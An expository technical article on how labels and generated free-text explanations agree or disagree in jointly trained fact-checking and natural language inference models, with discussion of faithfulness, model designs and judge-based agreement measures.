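# Inconsistency between labels and generated explanations in jointly trained models

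## What a joint model outputs, and how its label and explanation can disagree

A joint model is a single model that learns from labels and explanations together and outputs both. The label is the class it predicts for its input, and the explanation is free text that should justify the label. In automated fact-checking, the input is a claim with some evidence, the label is a verdict on the claim, and the explanation is there so that the reader doesn't have to take the verdict on trust. The explanation can only serve this purpose if it agrees with the verdict, and sometimes the two clearly disagree.

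In *E-BART*, Brand, Roitero and colleagues give an example of such a disagreement from their joint fact-checking model. The claim was that CBS is the network that aired The Millers, a television series. According to the evidence in the input, the series ran for 34 episodes over two seasons on CBS, which announced its cancellation. The model correctly output "Supports", but its explanation began "The Millers aired on CBS" and continued "it does not say whether it was the network that aired it".

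Brand and colleagues cite this output twice with approval, once to show that the model can express a failure to find relevant evidence and once to illustrate how explanations make people more sceptical. An accurate warning about insufficient evidence would help fact-checkers, who have to weigh sources and reconcile conflicting evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the criticism that current systems give them little beyond a verdict. But in this case the input contained the relevant sentence about The Millers, and the first half of the explanation repeats it. If the second half were true, the correct label would have been "Not enough info", which was available to the model but which it did not output.

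This output counts as correct in an accuracy score because its label is right, but its explanation may still mislead a reader. Brand and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge claims as true or false, with and without E-BART's explanations. With explanations, workers wrongly accepted fewer false claims (93 of 260 judgements, down from 122), which the paper reports as a gain in scepticism. They also wrongly rejected more true claims (47 of 260, up from 34). We can't tell from these totals how many of the extra errors came from explanations like the one about The Millers, though that kind of explanation would produce them.

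Researchers now also prompt a general-purpose large language model (LLM) for both a verdict and an explanation, as in the experiments in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026). The problem persists in these larger models. *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark that tests LLMs on Chinese misinformation, has a separate category for explanations that contradict themselves.

### The two tasks and their training data

Most research on such disagreements uses two tasks with nearly the same format. In natural language inference, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if neither holds. For the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck", the label is entailment, because leaning over the truck implies touching it.

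In claim verification, the model reads a claim and evidence and predicts the label *supports*, *refutes* or *not enough information*. One claim in E-BART's test data was that the actress Janet Leigh was incapable of writing. The model predicted "Refutes" and explained that she wrote four books between 1984 and 2002, two of them novels. The label and explanation agree, and both are correct.

The standard training set with explanations for natural language inference is e-SNLI. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues paid crowd workers to explain the labels in SNLI, an existing collection of about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. Each worker saw a pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential to the label, and wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. The researchers graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of 9.62%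 overall and 19.55% on entailment pairs, where workers often gave only part of the reason or repeated the premise.

The counterpart for claim verification is e-FEVER. It builds on *FEVER*, a dataset for which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) altered Wikipedia sentences to make 185,445 claims and had human annotators label them. Dominik Stammbach and Elliott Ash took 67,687 of these examples (50,000 for training and 17,687 for development) and generated explanations by having GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, summarise the retrieved evidence with respect to each claim. Where GPT-3 classified the evidence as insufficient, it produced a stock "null" explanation. Brand and colleagues trained one version of E-BART without these null cases, which left 40,702 of the 50,000 training examples, so nearly a fifth had no real explanation.

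In e-FEVER, people labelled the claims, while GPT-3 wrote the explanations from evidence found by an automatic retriever, so the two can disagree even in the training data. One example claims that the director of the film *Marnie* was "The Master of Nothing". In the evidence, the director is Alfred Hitchcock, "The Master of Suspense", but the dataset's label is "Not enough info". E-BART predicted "Refutes" and generated an explanation to match, and Brand and colleagues side with the model. Its label and explanation agreed with each other but not with the dataset, so agreement between a model's outputs has to be distinguished from correctness.

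The explanations in e-SNLI are people's reasons for labels they had already seen, and those in e-FEVER are summaries written by GPT-3. Neither dataset records why a model predicted a label. A model that imitates these explanations well has learned what a good justification looks like, which is a different skill from reporting why it predicted a label.

### Four faults

An explanation can support a label other than the one the model predicted, as in the Millers output. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from natural language inference. The premise is about two women and a man, and the hypothesis is that three women are sitting down eating. The model predicted neutral, but its explanation was "Two women and a man are three women", which is false and would point to entailment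 if it were true. This mismatch occurred even though the model uses a second network to predict the label from the explanation alone.

A mismatch of this kind doesn't show which output is wrong. With The Millers it was the explanation, but with LLMs there is some reason to suspect the label too. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) found that explanations of incorrect predictions cite more contradicting evidence, and less supporting evidence, than explanations of correct ones. A separate, transparent classifier decided which words counted as supporting or contradicting, so the finding is about cues in the input and provides little evidence about how the LLM works internally. It still suggests rechecking the label when the explanation disagrees with it.

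Another fault is an explanation that fits every label equally. Suppose that, for the man and the pickup truck, a model wrote: "Sentence 1 states that a man leans over a truck. Sentence 2 states that a man is touching a truck." This is accurate, but it fits neutral or contradiction as well as it fits entailment. Crowd workers wrote so much filler like this that e-SNLI used a list of templates to search the dataset for close matches, and 11% of the explanations were rewritten. Milder cases are harder to filter because the explanation contains a real reason. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park". It explains equally well why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park", so whether it supports the label depends on the input.

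Some templates have the opposite problem and fit one label too well. The e-SNLI list of uninformative patterns includes "[premise] is a rephrasing of [hypothesis]" for entailment, and Camburu and colleagues also single out "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs. E-BART's published outputs on e-SNLI include one of each. The wording reveals the label without giving a reason for it, which researchers call label leakage. Any check that only tests whether the explanation matches the label will pass these explanations.

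The third fault is mutual contradiction, in which a model gives two explanations, for inputs that share a context, that cannot both be true. In one pair from *Make Up Your Mind!*, the premise concerned a man talking to two guards. Given the hypothesis that the prisoner is talking to two guards in the prison cafeteria, the model predicted neutral and explained that "The man is not necessarily a prisoner". Given the hypothesis "A prisoner talks to two guards", it predicted entailment and explained that "A man is a prisoner". Each explanation supports its own label, so the contradiction is visible only when the two outputs are compared.

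Two explanations that contradict each other can both accurately report what the model did. In the paper on contradictions, Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers questions about a picture. Asked whether the picture shows an animal, the model answers yes, because there is a dog. Asked whether the same picture shows a husky, it answers no, because there is no dog. The model may have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other. Both explanations would then accurately report an unreliable process. A contradiction proves that something is wrong with either the explanations or the way the model reaches its labels, but finding out which takes further work.

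An explanation can also agree with the label, and even be true, without reporting what produced the label. For example, given the premise "A man is jogging through a park" and the hypothesis "A man is sleeping", a model predicts contradiction and explains that a man cannot jog and sleep at the same time. This is a good explanation, but in SNLI the word "sleeping" appears mostly in hypotheses labeled contradiction. The model could have learned to predict contradiction from that word alone, and its explanation would have been the same.

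The worry is realistic for SNLI. An earlier study that Camburu and colleagues cite found that a classifier given only the hypothesis gets 67% of the labels right. On the first 100 test pairs, Camburu and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only model got 66 labels right, while a hypothesis-only explanation generator scored 6.83, with partial credit for incomplete answers. They find this encouraging, since a model can't easily produce a correct explanation from word cues alone. But if those cues are enough for many labels and almost useless for explanations, a model that learns both can easily rely on them for labels and must produce explanations another way.

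### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual terms for this gap come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. The jogging explanation is plausible however the model reached its label, but it is faithful only if the clash between jogging and sleeping led the model to that label. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here, because the judge would ignore an obviously bad one.

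People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Annotators also cannot write faithful explanations for a training set, because they don't know how the model reaches its labels.

Plausibility and faithfulness may still go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) scored several LLMs on both, using GPT-4o to rate plausibility and interventions on each model's internal activations to measure faithfulness. The two scores were positively correlated on the e-SNLI dataset and more strongly so on ComVE. The paper urges caution because the sample was small. Even a solid trend across models is weak evidence about any particular explanation.

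Label-explanation agreement means that the explanation, read on its own, supports the label that the model predicted for the same input. Disagreement is evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but agreement doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind much of the field's work, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. From this they derive a test in which an interpretation is unfaithful if it leads to a different decision from the model's. The test relies only on the safer half of the assumption, that the same reasoning gives the same decision. The reasoning in the Millers explanation leads to "Not enough info", but the model predicted "Supports", so the explanation leaves out whatever produced that label. Perhaps some part of the model did fail to match the evidence to the claim, and the explanation reflects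 that failure, but it still wouldn't explain why the model predicted "Supports".

Inferring faithfulness from agreement also requires that the same decision imply the same reasoning, which is false in ordinary cases. A model can reach the same label from the word "sleeping" alone or by properly comparing the two sentences. Similarly, if a classifier relied entirely on word cues and a text generator then wrote the most persuasive case for each predicted label, the labels and explanations would agree almost perfectly, but no explanation would mention the cues.

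The measured rate of disagreement is a lower bound on the rate of unfaithful explanations. If 10% of explanations clearly support a different label from the one predicted, at least 10% are unfaithful, and the other 90% may or may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg would add that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any short explanation loses information about a large model, and that the useful question is how faithful a model's explanations are on a given task or type of input.

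Joint training is one proposed way to do better on that question. Brand and colleagues argue that a system with separate models for the label and the explanation does not describe its own decisions, and that explanations from a single model reflect those decisions more closely. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, do not assume this. They note that a large enough model could learn to predict labels and imitate human explanations equally well without the two skills sharing any information in its parameters. Such a model would be trained jointly but would work internally much like two separate models.

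## Choosing how the label and the explanation are connected

In a jointly trained model, the explanation can depend on the predicted label, the label can depend on the explanation, or both can depend only on the input. Most published designs fall into five groups.

| Design | The label depends on | The explanation depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Two output heads on a shared encoder | the input | the input |
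| Label first, then explanation, in one sequence | the input | the input and the label |
| Explanation first, then a label from the same model | the input and the explanation | the input |
| Explanation first, then a separate classifier | the explanation | the input |
| One explanation per possible label, then a choice | all the explanations, usually with the input | the input and the label it has to support |

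Write x for the input, y for the label and e for the explanation. The chain rule of probability allows either order:

p(y, e|x) = p(y|x) p(e|x, y) = p(e|x) p(y|x, e)

In theory, then, a label-first model and an explanation-first model can describe the same distribution. In practice, each model finishes its first output before starting the second and doesn't revise it, so a mistake in the first carries over to the second. A model with two separate heads is more restricted because it computes p(y|x) p(e|x), so for a given input the choice of label doesn't affect the explanation.

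### Two heads on a shared encoder

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, trained a two-headed model on articles from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website. Each article discusses a claim in about 900 words on average and ends with a short justification of the verdict, which is one of six ratings from "true" to "pants on fire". The model receives the claim and the article without its justification. One head predicts the verdict, and the other scores every sentence in the article and selects four to copy as the explanation. The researchers trained the second head to choose the four sentences whose wording best matched the journalists' justification.

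Both heads use the output of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and learned weights between them let each head draw on features computed for the other. But the verdict head doesn't receive the selected sentences, and the sentence head doesn't receive the verdict. The training loss is a weighted sum:

L = γ · L(explanation) + η · L(verdict)

Each term in the loss is a cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the correct target. Atanasova and colleagues settled on weights of 0.9 for the explanation and 0.1 for the verdict, which brought the two terms to roughly the same scale.

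Each term in the standard joint loss compares one output with its own target, and no term compares the explanation with the predicted verdict. Suppose the model selects sentences that make a claim look false but predicts "true". The loss includes the error in whichever output missed its target and adds nothing for the mismatch. Some training methods add a penalty for mismatches. Without one, agreement is a by-product of accuracy, since the outputs agree if both match their targets and the targets agree.

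The label and the explanation can each be accurate and still often disagree. Suppose a task has three labels, the predicted label is correct 90% of the time, and the explanation supports the correct label 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and fall evenly on the two wrong labels, both outputs are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and wrong in the same way in another 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5%. They agree 81.5% of the time, so nearly one explanation in five supports a label that the model didn't predict. With the same accuracies, agreement can range from 80% to 100% depending on how the errors coincide, so the independent case is close to the worst.

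In practice, errors in the label and the explanation are correlated, because an input that is hard for one output is usually hard for the other. This is true even when the outputs come from separately trained models. Brand and colleagues measured agreement above 85% for such models with a label accuracy of 79%, which is more agreement than independent, evenly spread errors could produce. A high agreement rate is therefore not enough by itself to show that joint training has connected the outputs.

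The experiment on PolitiFact articles offers some evidence that a shared encoder connects the label and the explanation. Joint training raised the verdict score slightly, from 0.313 to 0.323 in macro F1, an average over the six verdicts that gives rare ones equal weight. It lowered the explanation's ROUGE-2 score, which measures how many word pairs the explanation shares with the journalists' justification, from 13.51 to 12.90. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the jointly trained explanation head starts to give more weight to the information needed to check the claim, which needn't be in the sentences closest to the journalists' wording. Consistent with this, a verdict model trained only on those closest sentences scored 0.300, below the 0.313 of a model trained on the whole article, so the sentences must leave out something that matters for the verdict.

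One of their examples is a claim that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The separately trained model mostly selected sentences that repeat the claim. The joint model also selected a sentence giving the number of cancelled trials, 699,924, which a reader needs to check the claim, but its ROUGE score was still lower.

The joint model's explanations scored lower on ROUGE, but human raters tended to prefer them. Three annotators ranked explanations for 40 claims and on average placed the joint model's ahead of the separate model's for coverage (1.68 against 1.89, where lower is better) and overall quality (1.90 against 2.03). In a second test, pairs of annotators guessed the verdict from the explanation alone. Both guessed correctly for 30.0% of the joint model's explanations and 23.7% of the separate model's. However, the annotators agreed poorly with each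 other. The second test compared their guesses with the correct verdict, and neither test measured whether an explanation matched the verdict that the model itself predicted.

### Label first, then explanation

To make the explanation depend on the label, a model can output the label first. Camburu and colleagues built an early version for e-SNLI. Their model encodes the premise and hypothesis, and a classifier predicts the label from this encoding. A text generator receives the same encoding, with the label as the first word of the explanation. Generating explanations barely changed the label accuracy, which was 83.96%, against 84.01% for the same model without explanations. But among the first 100 test pairs, only about 35% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs were correct.

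*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) uses T5, a pretrained model that turns one text into another, with no special architecture. It puts the word "explain" in front of the input, and the target text is the label, then "explanation:", then the explanation. T5 predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the input and all the tokens before it, so putting the label first is enough to give p(y|x) p(e|x, y). The loss is the ordinary one for next-token prediction.

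The model finishes the label before it starts the explanation, so nothing in the explanation can change the label. Learning to explain could still have changed the label through the shared parameters, but in WT5 it seems to have had little effect. When Narang and colleagues reduced the number of e-SNLI explanations in the training data to 100, label accuracy stayed roughly constant, while the generated explanations gradually moved away from the human wording. Crowd workers judged that 90 of 100 explanations from the fully trained model supported its predicted label, and they accepted only 78 of 100 explanations from the dataset itself. Narang and colleagues still warn that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

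This design is weakest when the model predicts the wrong label. During training, the model learns to predict each token from the correct preceding tokens rather than from its own predictions, a procedure called teacher forcing. In a label-first model the preceding tokens include the label, so every explanation in the training data follows a correct label. At test time, the explanation follows whatever label the model predicted. If that label is wrong, the model has to continue from an input and a label that don't fit together. The input favours an explanation of the correct label while the label word favours an explanation of the wrong one, a conflict that never occurred in training.

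Sometimes the explanation supports an incorrect label. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, the label-first model seems to have missed the words "facing the camera" in the premise and predicted neutral instead of entailment, the correct label. Its explanation was a reasonable justification for neutral. An explanation based on the input would have explained the sentences better but contradicted the predicted label.

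Evaluations can easily miss these cases. Camburu and colleagues scored explanations only for the 80 of 100 pairs where the predicted label was correct, because a wrong label can't have a correct explanation. This is a sensible way to measure correctness, but it excludes the pairs with wrong labels, which teacher forcing doesn't prepare the model for. Tests of a label-first model should report agreement between label and explanation separately for correct and incorrect labels.

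The order of training also matters. Yang and Rocha (2024), in *Take It Easy*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on AVeriTeC, which contains real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and adds a label for conflicting evidence to the usual three. When the model learned labels and explanations together from the start, its macro F1 was 44.2, and its score on the conflicting-evidence label was zero. When it learned labels first and then labels with explanations, macro F1 rose to 69.4. On PubHealth, a set of health claims, the same change raised macro F1 from 59.2 to 72.3.

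Most of this gain came from the first step, learning the labels. A model that stopped there scored 66.3 on AVeriTeC and 74.1 on PubHealth, so adding explanations helped a little on one dataset and hurt a little on the other. In the best cases, 64 explanations written by a large language model were enough for the second step to keep macro F1 at about 67 on both datasets. Someone with many labels and few explanations can therefore train a usable label-first model, but the model mostly learns the format from so few examples.

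On AVeriTeC, the explanations improved along with the labels on every metric that Yang and Rocha used. On PubHealth, the explanations hardly changed, although macro F1 for the labels rose by 13 points. This is only weak evidence that labels can improve without their explanations. The gains were largest on the two rarest labels, and overall accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 83.1%, so the average over all explanations would have changed little even if the explanations had improved with the labels.

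Prompted models often use the label-first order as well. Yang and Rocha asked GPT-4-turbo for a single structured reply with an "answer" field followed by a "reason" field. It reached a macro F1 of 71.6 on AVeriTeC without fine-tuning. If the model fills in the fields in that order, its reason depends on its answer and can't change it, as in WT5. Swapping the two fields would give an explanation-first model.

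Asking a model for reasoning doesn't reliably improve its verdict. *Improving the fact-checking performance of language models* (Kumar, Mazumder and colleagues, 2025) tested five open-weight models on RAW-FC, a set of about 2,000 claims with the verdicts true, half-true and false. The models were prompted to summarize the claim and its evidence, then give a verdict. When the prompt also asked for reasoning, macro F1 fell for four of the five models, from 0.62 to 0.49 for Llama. On LIAR-RAW, a larger dataset with six verdicts, the difference was small.

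### Explanation first, then label

E-BART, the joint fact-checking model behind the output about The Millers, uses the opposite order. It has an encoder for the claim and evidence and a decoder that generates text. At test time the decoder first generates the whole explanation. It then runs once more over the finished text, and a small classifier computes the verdict from the decoder's internal state at the end of the explanation. That state depends on the encoded input and on every word of the explanation, so the model computes p(e|x) p(y|x, e). The loss that Brand and colleagues used is again a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

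L = α · L(explanation) + (1 − α) · L(label)

A slightly different form of the gap in the two-headed loss remains. During training, the decoder receives the dataset's explanation, and the label term scores the label that the classifier predicts from it. The loss doesn't include the explanation the model would have generated. At test time, the classifier receives that generated explanation instead of the dataset's. Usually only the wording will differ, but when the generated explanation is vague or wrong, the classifier gets a kind of input it rarely or never saw in training.

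The classifier can also predict the label from the evidence alone, because nothing in the architecture forces it to use the explanation. This may have happened with The Millers, where the label matched the evidence but the explanation didn't.

Using one model for both outputs made little difference to the quality of either. E-BART's label accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 78.9% for a pair of separate BART models trained on the same data, and their ROUGE scores were within a point of each other. The effect on labels was also about a point or less in the PolitiFact model and in Camburu and colleagues' label-first model. Accuracy is therefore little reason to choose or avoid joint training, and the case for it depends on the connection between the outputs.

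Camburu and colleagues also built a model for e-SNLI in which one network generates an explanation from the two sentences and another, trained separately, predicts the label from the explanation alone. This gives p(e|x) p(y|e). The design suits e-SNLI because the human explanations nearly always reveal their label; the second network predicted it correctly from 96.83% of them. Label accuracy was 81.71%, about two points lower than in the label-first model, but the share of correct explanations among correctly labelled pairs rose from about 35% to 64%. Part of that rise came from adding an attention mechanism, which lets the generator focus on particular words of the input. Without it, the share was about 50%. The researchers had also chosen the label-first model's settings for label accuracy alone, which may account for more of the difference.

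Camburu and colleagues conclude that a correct label from this design is more likely to be right for the right reasons. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, disagree. They argue that the generator has learned to explain the correct label, so it must first infer that label. Because of the label leakage in e-SNLI, the second network then only has to recognise the explanation's template. The label does depend on the explanation, but perhaps only on this template, which gives no reason for the label.

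Another limitation affects tasks where the explanation isn't meant to stand alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life with human explanations. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". A classifier that gets only this sentence and the answer options has to infer the question. With human explanations, such a classifier was 84.84% accurate, and adding the question raised this to 90.42%. The gain was 12 points on a later version of the dataset but only one point on e-SNLI, because Camburu and colleagues had asked their annotators for self-contained explanations.

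An explanation generator that never trains on labels also produces less informative explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues' CoS-E classifier found the correct answer 53% of the time when given explanations from such a generator, and 62% of the time when given explanations from a label-first model. On e-SNLI the difference was about one point. These results support using the joint model rather than the strict pipeline when explanations are short and depend on the question, although the test measures how well explanations point to the correct answer, not the predicted one.

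### One explanation for each label

Kumar and Talukdar's own system, NILE, generates an explanation for every possible label before it chooses one. It has three generators, each trained only on human explanations for one label. Given a pair of sentences, one generator explains why the label is entailment, another why it is neutral, and the third why it is contradiction. A classifier then scores the three explanations together with the sentences, and NILE outputs the highest-scoring label and its explanation.

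In NILE, agreement between the label and the explanation is largely built in, because the explanation always comes from a generator trained to support the chosen label. But Kumar and Talukdar also built a baseline with the same agreement, in which an ordinary classifier predicts the label from the two sentences alone and the system then displays the explanation generated for that label. The baseline's accuracy was 91.49%, and annotators judged 81.4 of 100 explanations correct on average, compared with 90.73% and 82.4 for a standard version of NILE. A reader couldn't tell the two systems apart from their outputs, even though the baseline's explanations had no effect on its labels.

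Unlike the baseline, NILE lets a tester change the explanations and see whether the label changes. Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label from another example, which should greatly reduce accuracy if the classifier relies on their content. In a version with ordinary training, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. The classifier had presumably learned to recognise an entailment explanation, for example, by its form, and then checked the sentences directly for entailment.

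To correct this, they added training examples in which the real explanation had to score higher than random explanations of the same form. The swap then cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to guessing among three labels. A more common test, which gives the classifier only the explanations and not the sentences, would have wrongly suggested that the faulty classifier relied on its explanations more, because it was 69.4% accurate and the corrected one 46.1%.

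Even the corrected version may not follow the reasoning. A random explanation is usually about other people and objects, so the classifier could learn to reject it for being off topic. Kumar and Talukdar accept that other biases may remain, and see the main advantage of their design as making those biases testable. The design needs a generator for each label, which is practical for three labels but not for CoS-E, whose questions together have thousands of different answer options.

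Kumar and colleagues' 2025 fact-checking system works in a similar way with larger models. A large language model sorts the evidence into supporting and refuting sentences and writes a justification for each side. A smaller classifier then learns to predict the verdict from the claim and both justifications. On RAW-FC, its macro F1 reached 0.88 when Llama wrote the justifications. The best earlier system in their comparison scored 0.61, and the best model they fine-tuned on the raw evidence scored 0.66.

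Kumar and colleagues treat the two justifications as the system's explanation. One supports the claim and the other opposes it, but neither explains why the classifier reached its verdict, so it makes little sense to ask whether the explanation agrees with the verdict. It is also unclear what the classifier learns from the justifications. When Kumar and colleagues prompted Llama itself to choose a verdict from them, its macro F1 was only 0.35. Training on the task may explain much of the classifier's advantage. But the classifier may also have learned to use cues in the wording, such as a more strained tone in the justification with weaker evidence, much as the first version of NILE used the form of its explanations. Removing either justification lowered the score, so the classifier uses both. Swapping in justifications from other claims with the same verdict would test whether it uses their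 arguments.

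## Checking whether an explanation supports its label

To measure label-explanation agreement, a reader who hasn't seen the predicted label decides which label the explanation supports. People can do this for a few hundred outputs. For thousands, researchers train a judge model on claims that people have already labelled, each paired with an explanation. The judge then predicts a label for each new claim from the claim and the tested model's explanation, without seeing the evidence. The agreement rate is the share of claims for which the judge's label matches the tested model's label, whether or not that label is correct.

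### The test on E-BART

Brand and colleagues used this procedure to compare E-BART with Separate-BART, the pair of separate models trained on the same data. Both systems started from the same pretrained weights. The judge was another BART classifier, fine-tuned separately from both systems on the human labels and GPT-3 explanations in e-FEVER.

| | Agreement, all claims | Agreement, without "not enough info" | Label accuracy, all claims | Label accuracy, without "not enough info" |
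|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-BART (joint) | 86.8% | 91.8% | 78.2% | 87.2% |
| Separate-BART | 85.8% | 90.4% | 78.9% | 88.1% |

The joint model's outputs agreed slightly more often. Brand and colleagues call this "not conclusive proof" but take it as some evidence that joint training makes the two outputs more consistent.

E-BART's outputs disagreed on 13.2% of claims and the separate models' outputs on 14.2%, so joint training removed at most about one mismatch in fourteen. When the evidence clearly refutes a claim, a decent classifier predicts "Refutes" and a decent generator summarises the refuting evidence, so their outputs match even though the two models aren't connected. Most of E-BART's agreement could arise in the same way.

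Even that small gain may have another cause. E-BART computes its label after its explanation, while Separate-BART's classifier sees only the claim and the evidence, so the systems differ in output order as well as in whether they share parameters. A better comparison would add a separately trained classifier that also reads the finished explanation. If its labels agreed with the explanations 86.8% of the time, output order alone would be enough to explain the gain. The training settings also differed. E-BART updated its parameters after every four examples, while the separate classifier did so after every 32, because Brand and colleagues had trouble getting it to converge.

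The test also lacks a control in which the judge sees the claim with no explanation, or with an explanation from another claim. A judge could guess some labels from the claim alone. For example, "Janet Leigh was incapable of writing" sounds like an altered sentence, which suggests "Refutes". If the tested model picks up the same cue, the two labels will match whatever the explanation contains. Subtracting the control's result as a baseline would help show how much of the 86.8% depends on the explanations.

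Brand and colleagues report a single figure for each system, without a confidence interval or repeated training runs. If claims with null explanations were removed from the development set in the same proportion as from the training set, about 14,400 claims remained. Treating the two results as independent samples of that size gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.8 points for the difference, so the choice of claims probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But retraining a model with a different random seed also changes its outputs, and measuring that effect would require repeated runs.

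### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge model makes mistakes, and most of them look like mismatches. Suppose that the judge identifies the label an explanation really supports with probability r, and that its errors fall evenly on the other two labels. If the true agreement rate is a, the measured rate m is:

m = a · r + (1 − a) · (1 − r)/2

The first term covers explanations that agree and that the judge reads correctly. The second covers explanations that disagree but that the judge misreads as supporting the predicted label. Solving for a gives:

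a = (m − (1 − r)/2) / (r − (1 − r)/2)

Brand and colleagues don't report how accurate their judge was. If it was right 92% of the time, E-BART's corrected agreement rate would be (0.868 − 0.04)/0.88, or about 94.1%, and Separate-BART's would be about 93.0%. More than half of the measured mismatches would then be the judge's errors. If the judge was right 95% of the time, E-BART's corrected rate would be 91.1%. If it was right only 86.8% of the time, E-BART's corrected rate would be 100%, and all of its measured mismatches would be the judge's errors.

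The correction hardly changes the gap between the systems if the judge is equally accurate on both. But a one-point difference in its accuracy could nearly close the gap. If the judge were right on 92% of E-BART's explanations and 91% of Separate-BART's, the corrected rates would be 94.1% and 94.0%. Such a difference is plausible because the judge was trained on e-FEVER's explanations, and E-BART's wording is slightly closer to theirs, with a ROUGE-1 score of 73.6 against 73.1.

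Errors may also be spread very unevenly across labels. Brand and colleagues trained the judge on the version of e-FEVER without GPT-3's stock null explanations. In the remaining "not enough info" examples, a human annotator considered the evidence insufficient, but GPT-3 summarised it anyway, so the judge had to learn this label from explanations that may well support a different one. This could partly explain why agreement rises by about five points when these claims are left out.

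Anyone using a judge should therefore have people read a sample of the tested model's explanations and record which label each one supports, then compare the judge's answers with theirs. The sample has to be fairly large. With 300 explanations, a measured accuracy of 92% has a margin of error of about three points either way, which would leave E-BART's corrected agreement anywhere between 91% and 97%. A larger sample also lets them estimate the judge's error rate for each label separately instead of assuming the rates are equal.

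### Agreement on wrong verdicts

The same overall agreement rate can result from opposite kinds of behaviour. E-BART's label was wrong for 21.8% of claims. If the judge's results are accurate, an overall agreement of 86.8% could mean that the explanation supports every correct label and 39% of the wrong ones. A careful reader could then spot most of the model's mistakes, because the explanation contradicts the label. The same figure could also mean that the explanation supports every wrong label and 83% of the correct ones, so that readers would see no sign of any mistake and would have reason to doubt one correct label in six.

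Agreement between an explanation and its label is desirable when the label is correct, but it can do harm when the label is wrong. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) gives examples from a test in which corrupted justifications misled a fact-verification model. One claim was that Jammu and Kashmir had been removed from a United Nations list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, it had never been on the Security Council's agenda. The model predicted that the evidence supported the claim, with the explanation that the region's absence from the agenda indicated its removal. A judge model would correctly count this as agreement, since the explanation supports the predicted label.

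As models become more accurate, overall agreement can hide more of the contradictions between wrong labels and their explanations. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* used DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, to classify 25,000 film reviews, and 96.5% of its labels were correct, leaving about 875 wrong. If the explanation contradicted the label in all 875 cases, overall agreement would fall by only 3.5 points. Agreement tests should therefore report results for correct and incorrect labels separately for all models, not only label-first ones.

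*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) defines a related measure, *error verifiability*, as the extent to which a justification lets a reader determine whether an answer is correct. The score gives balanced weight to correct and incorrect answers, and to cases that readers would have judged correctly or incorrectly without the justification. A model therefore can't score well merely by usually being right and always sounding convincing. The paper proposes two methods for improving the score, both of which add information from outside the original justification. One compares the justification with alternative answers from the same model, and the other uses external fact-checking.

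### Reading the explanation without the input

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a classifier on explanations alone, which avoids the problem of cues in the claim. The table shows how often it predicted the correct label from each kind of explanation.

| Source of the explanations | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Joint model | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
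| Generator trained without labels | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |

The joint model's advantage is 1.4 points on e-SNLI, about as small as E-BART's, and around eight points on the two versions of CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the amount of data may explain the difference. The e-SNLI training set has 549,357 examples for three labels, so a generator can learn from the explanations alone what distinguishes the labels. CoS-E v1.0 has only 7,610 training examples and 6,387 different answer options. Claim verification also has three labels, and E-BART had tens of thousands of examples, so if this explanation is right, joint training should give only a small gain there.

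Because these scores use the correct label, they can be higher or lower than the rate of agreement between explanations and predicted labels. If a model predicts the wrong label and generates an explanation to match, the output counts as a failure, although the judge-model test would count it as agreement. An output with the wrong label but an explanation that supports the correct one counts as a success, where the judge-model test would find a mismatch. Wiegreffe and colleagues used the correct label because their later experiments add noise to the inputs, and under heavy noise the predictions degenerate until no classifier could recover them.

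The comparison also has the same weakness as Brand and colleagues' experiment, with the order reversed. The joint model generates its explanation after a label, while the other generator receives no label. Testing a separately trained generator that receives the predicted label as input would show whether joint training adds anything beyond access to the label.

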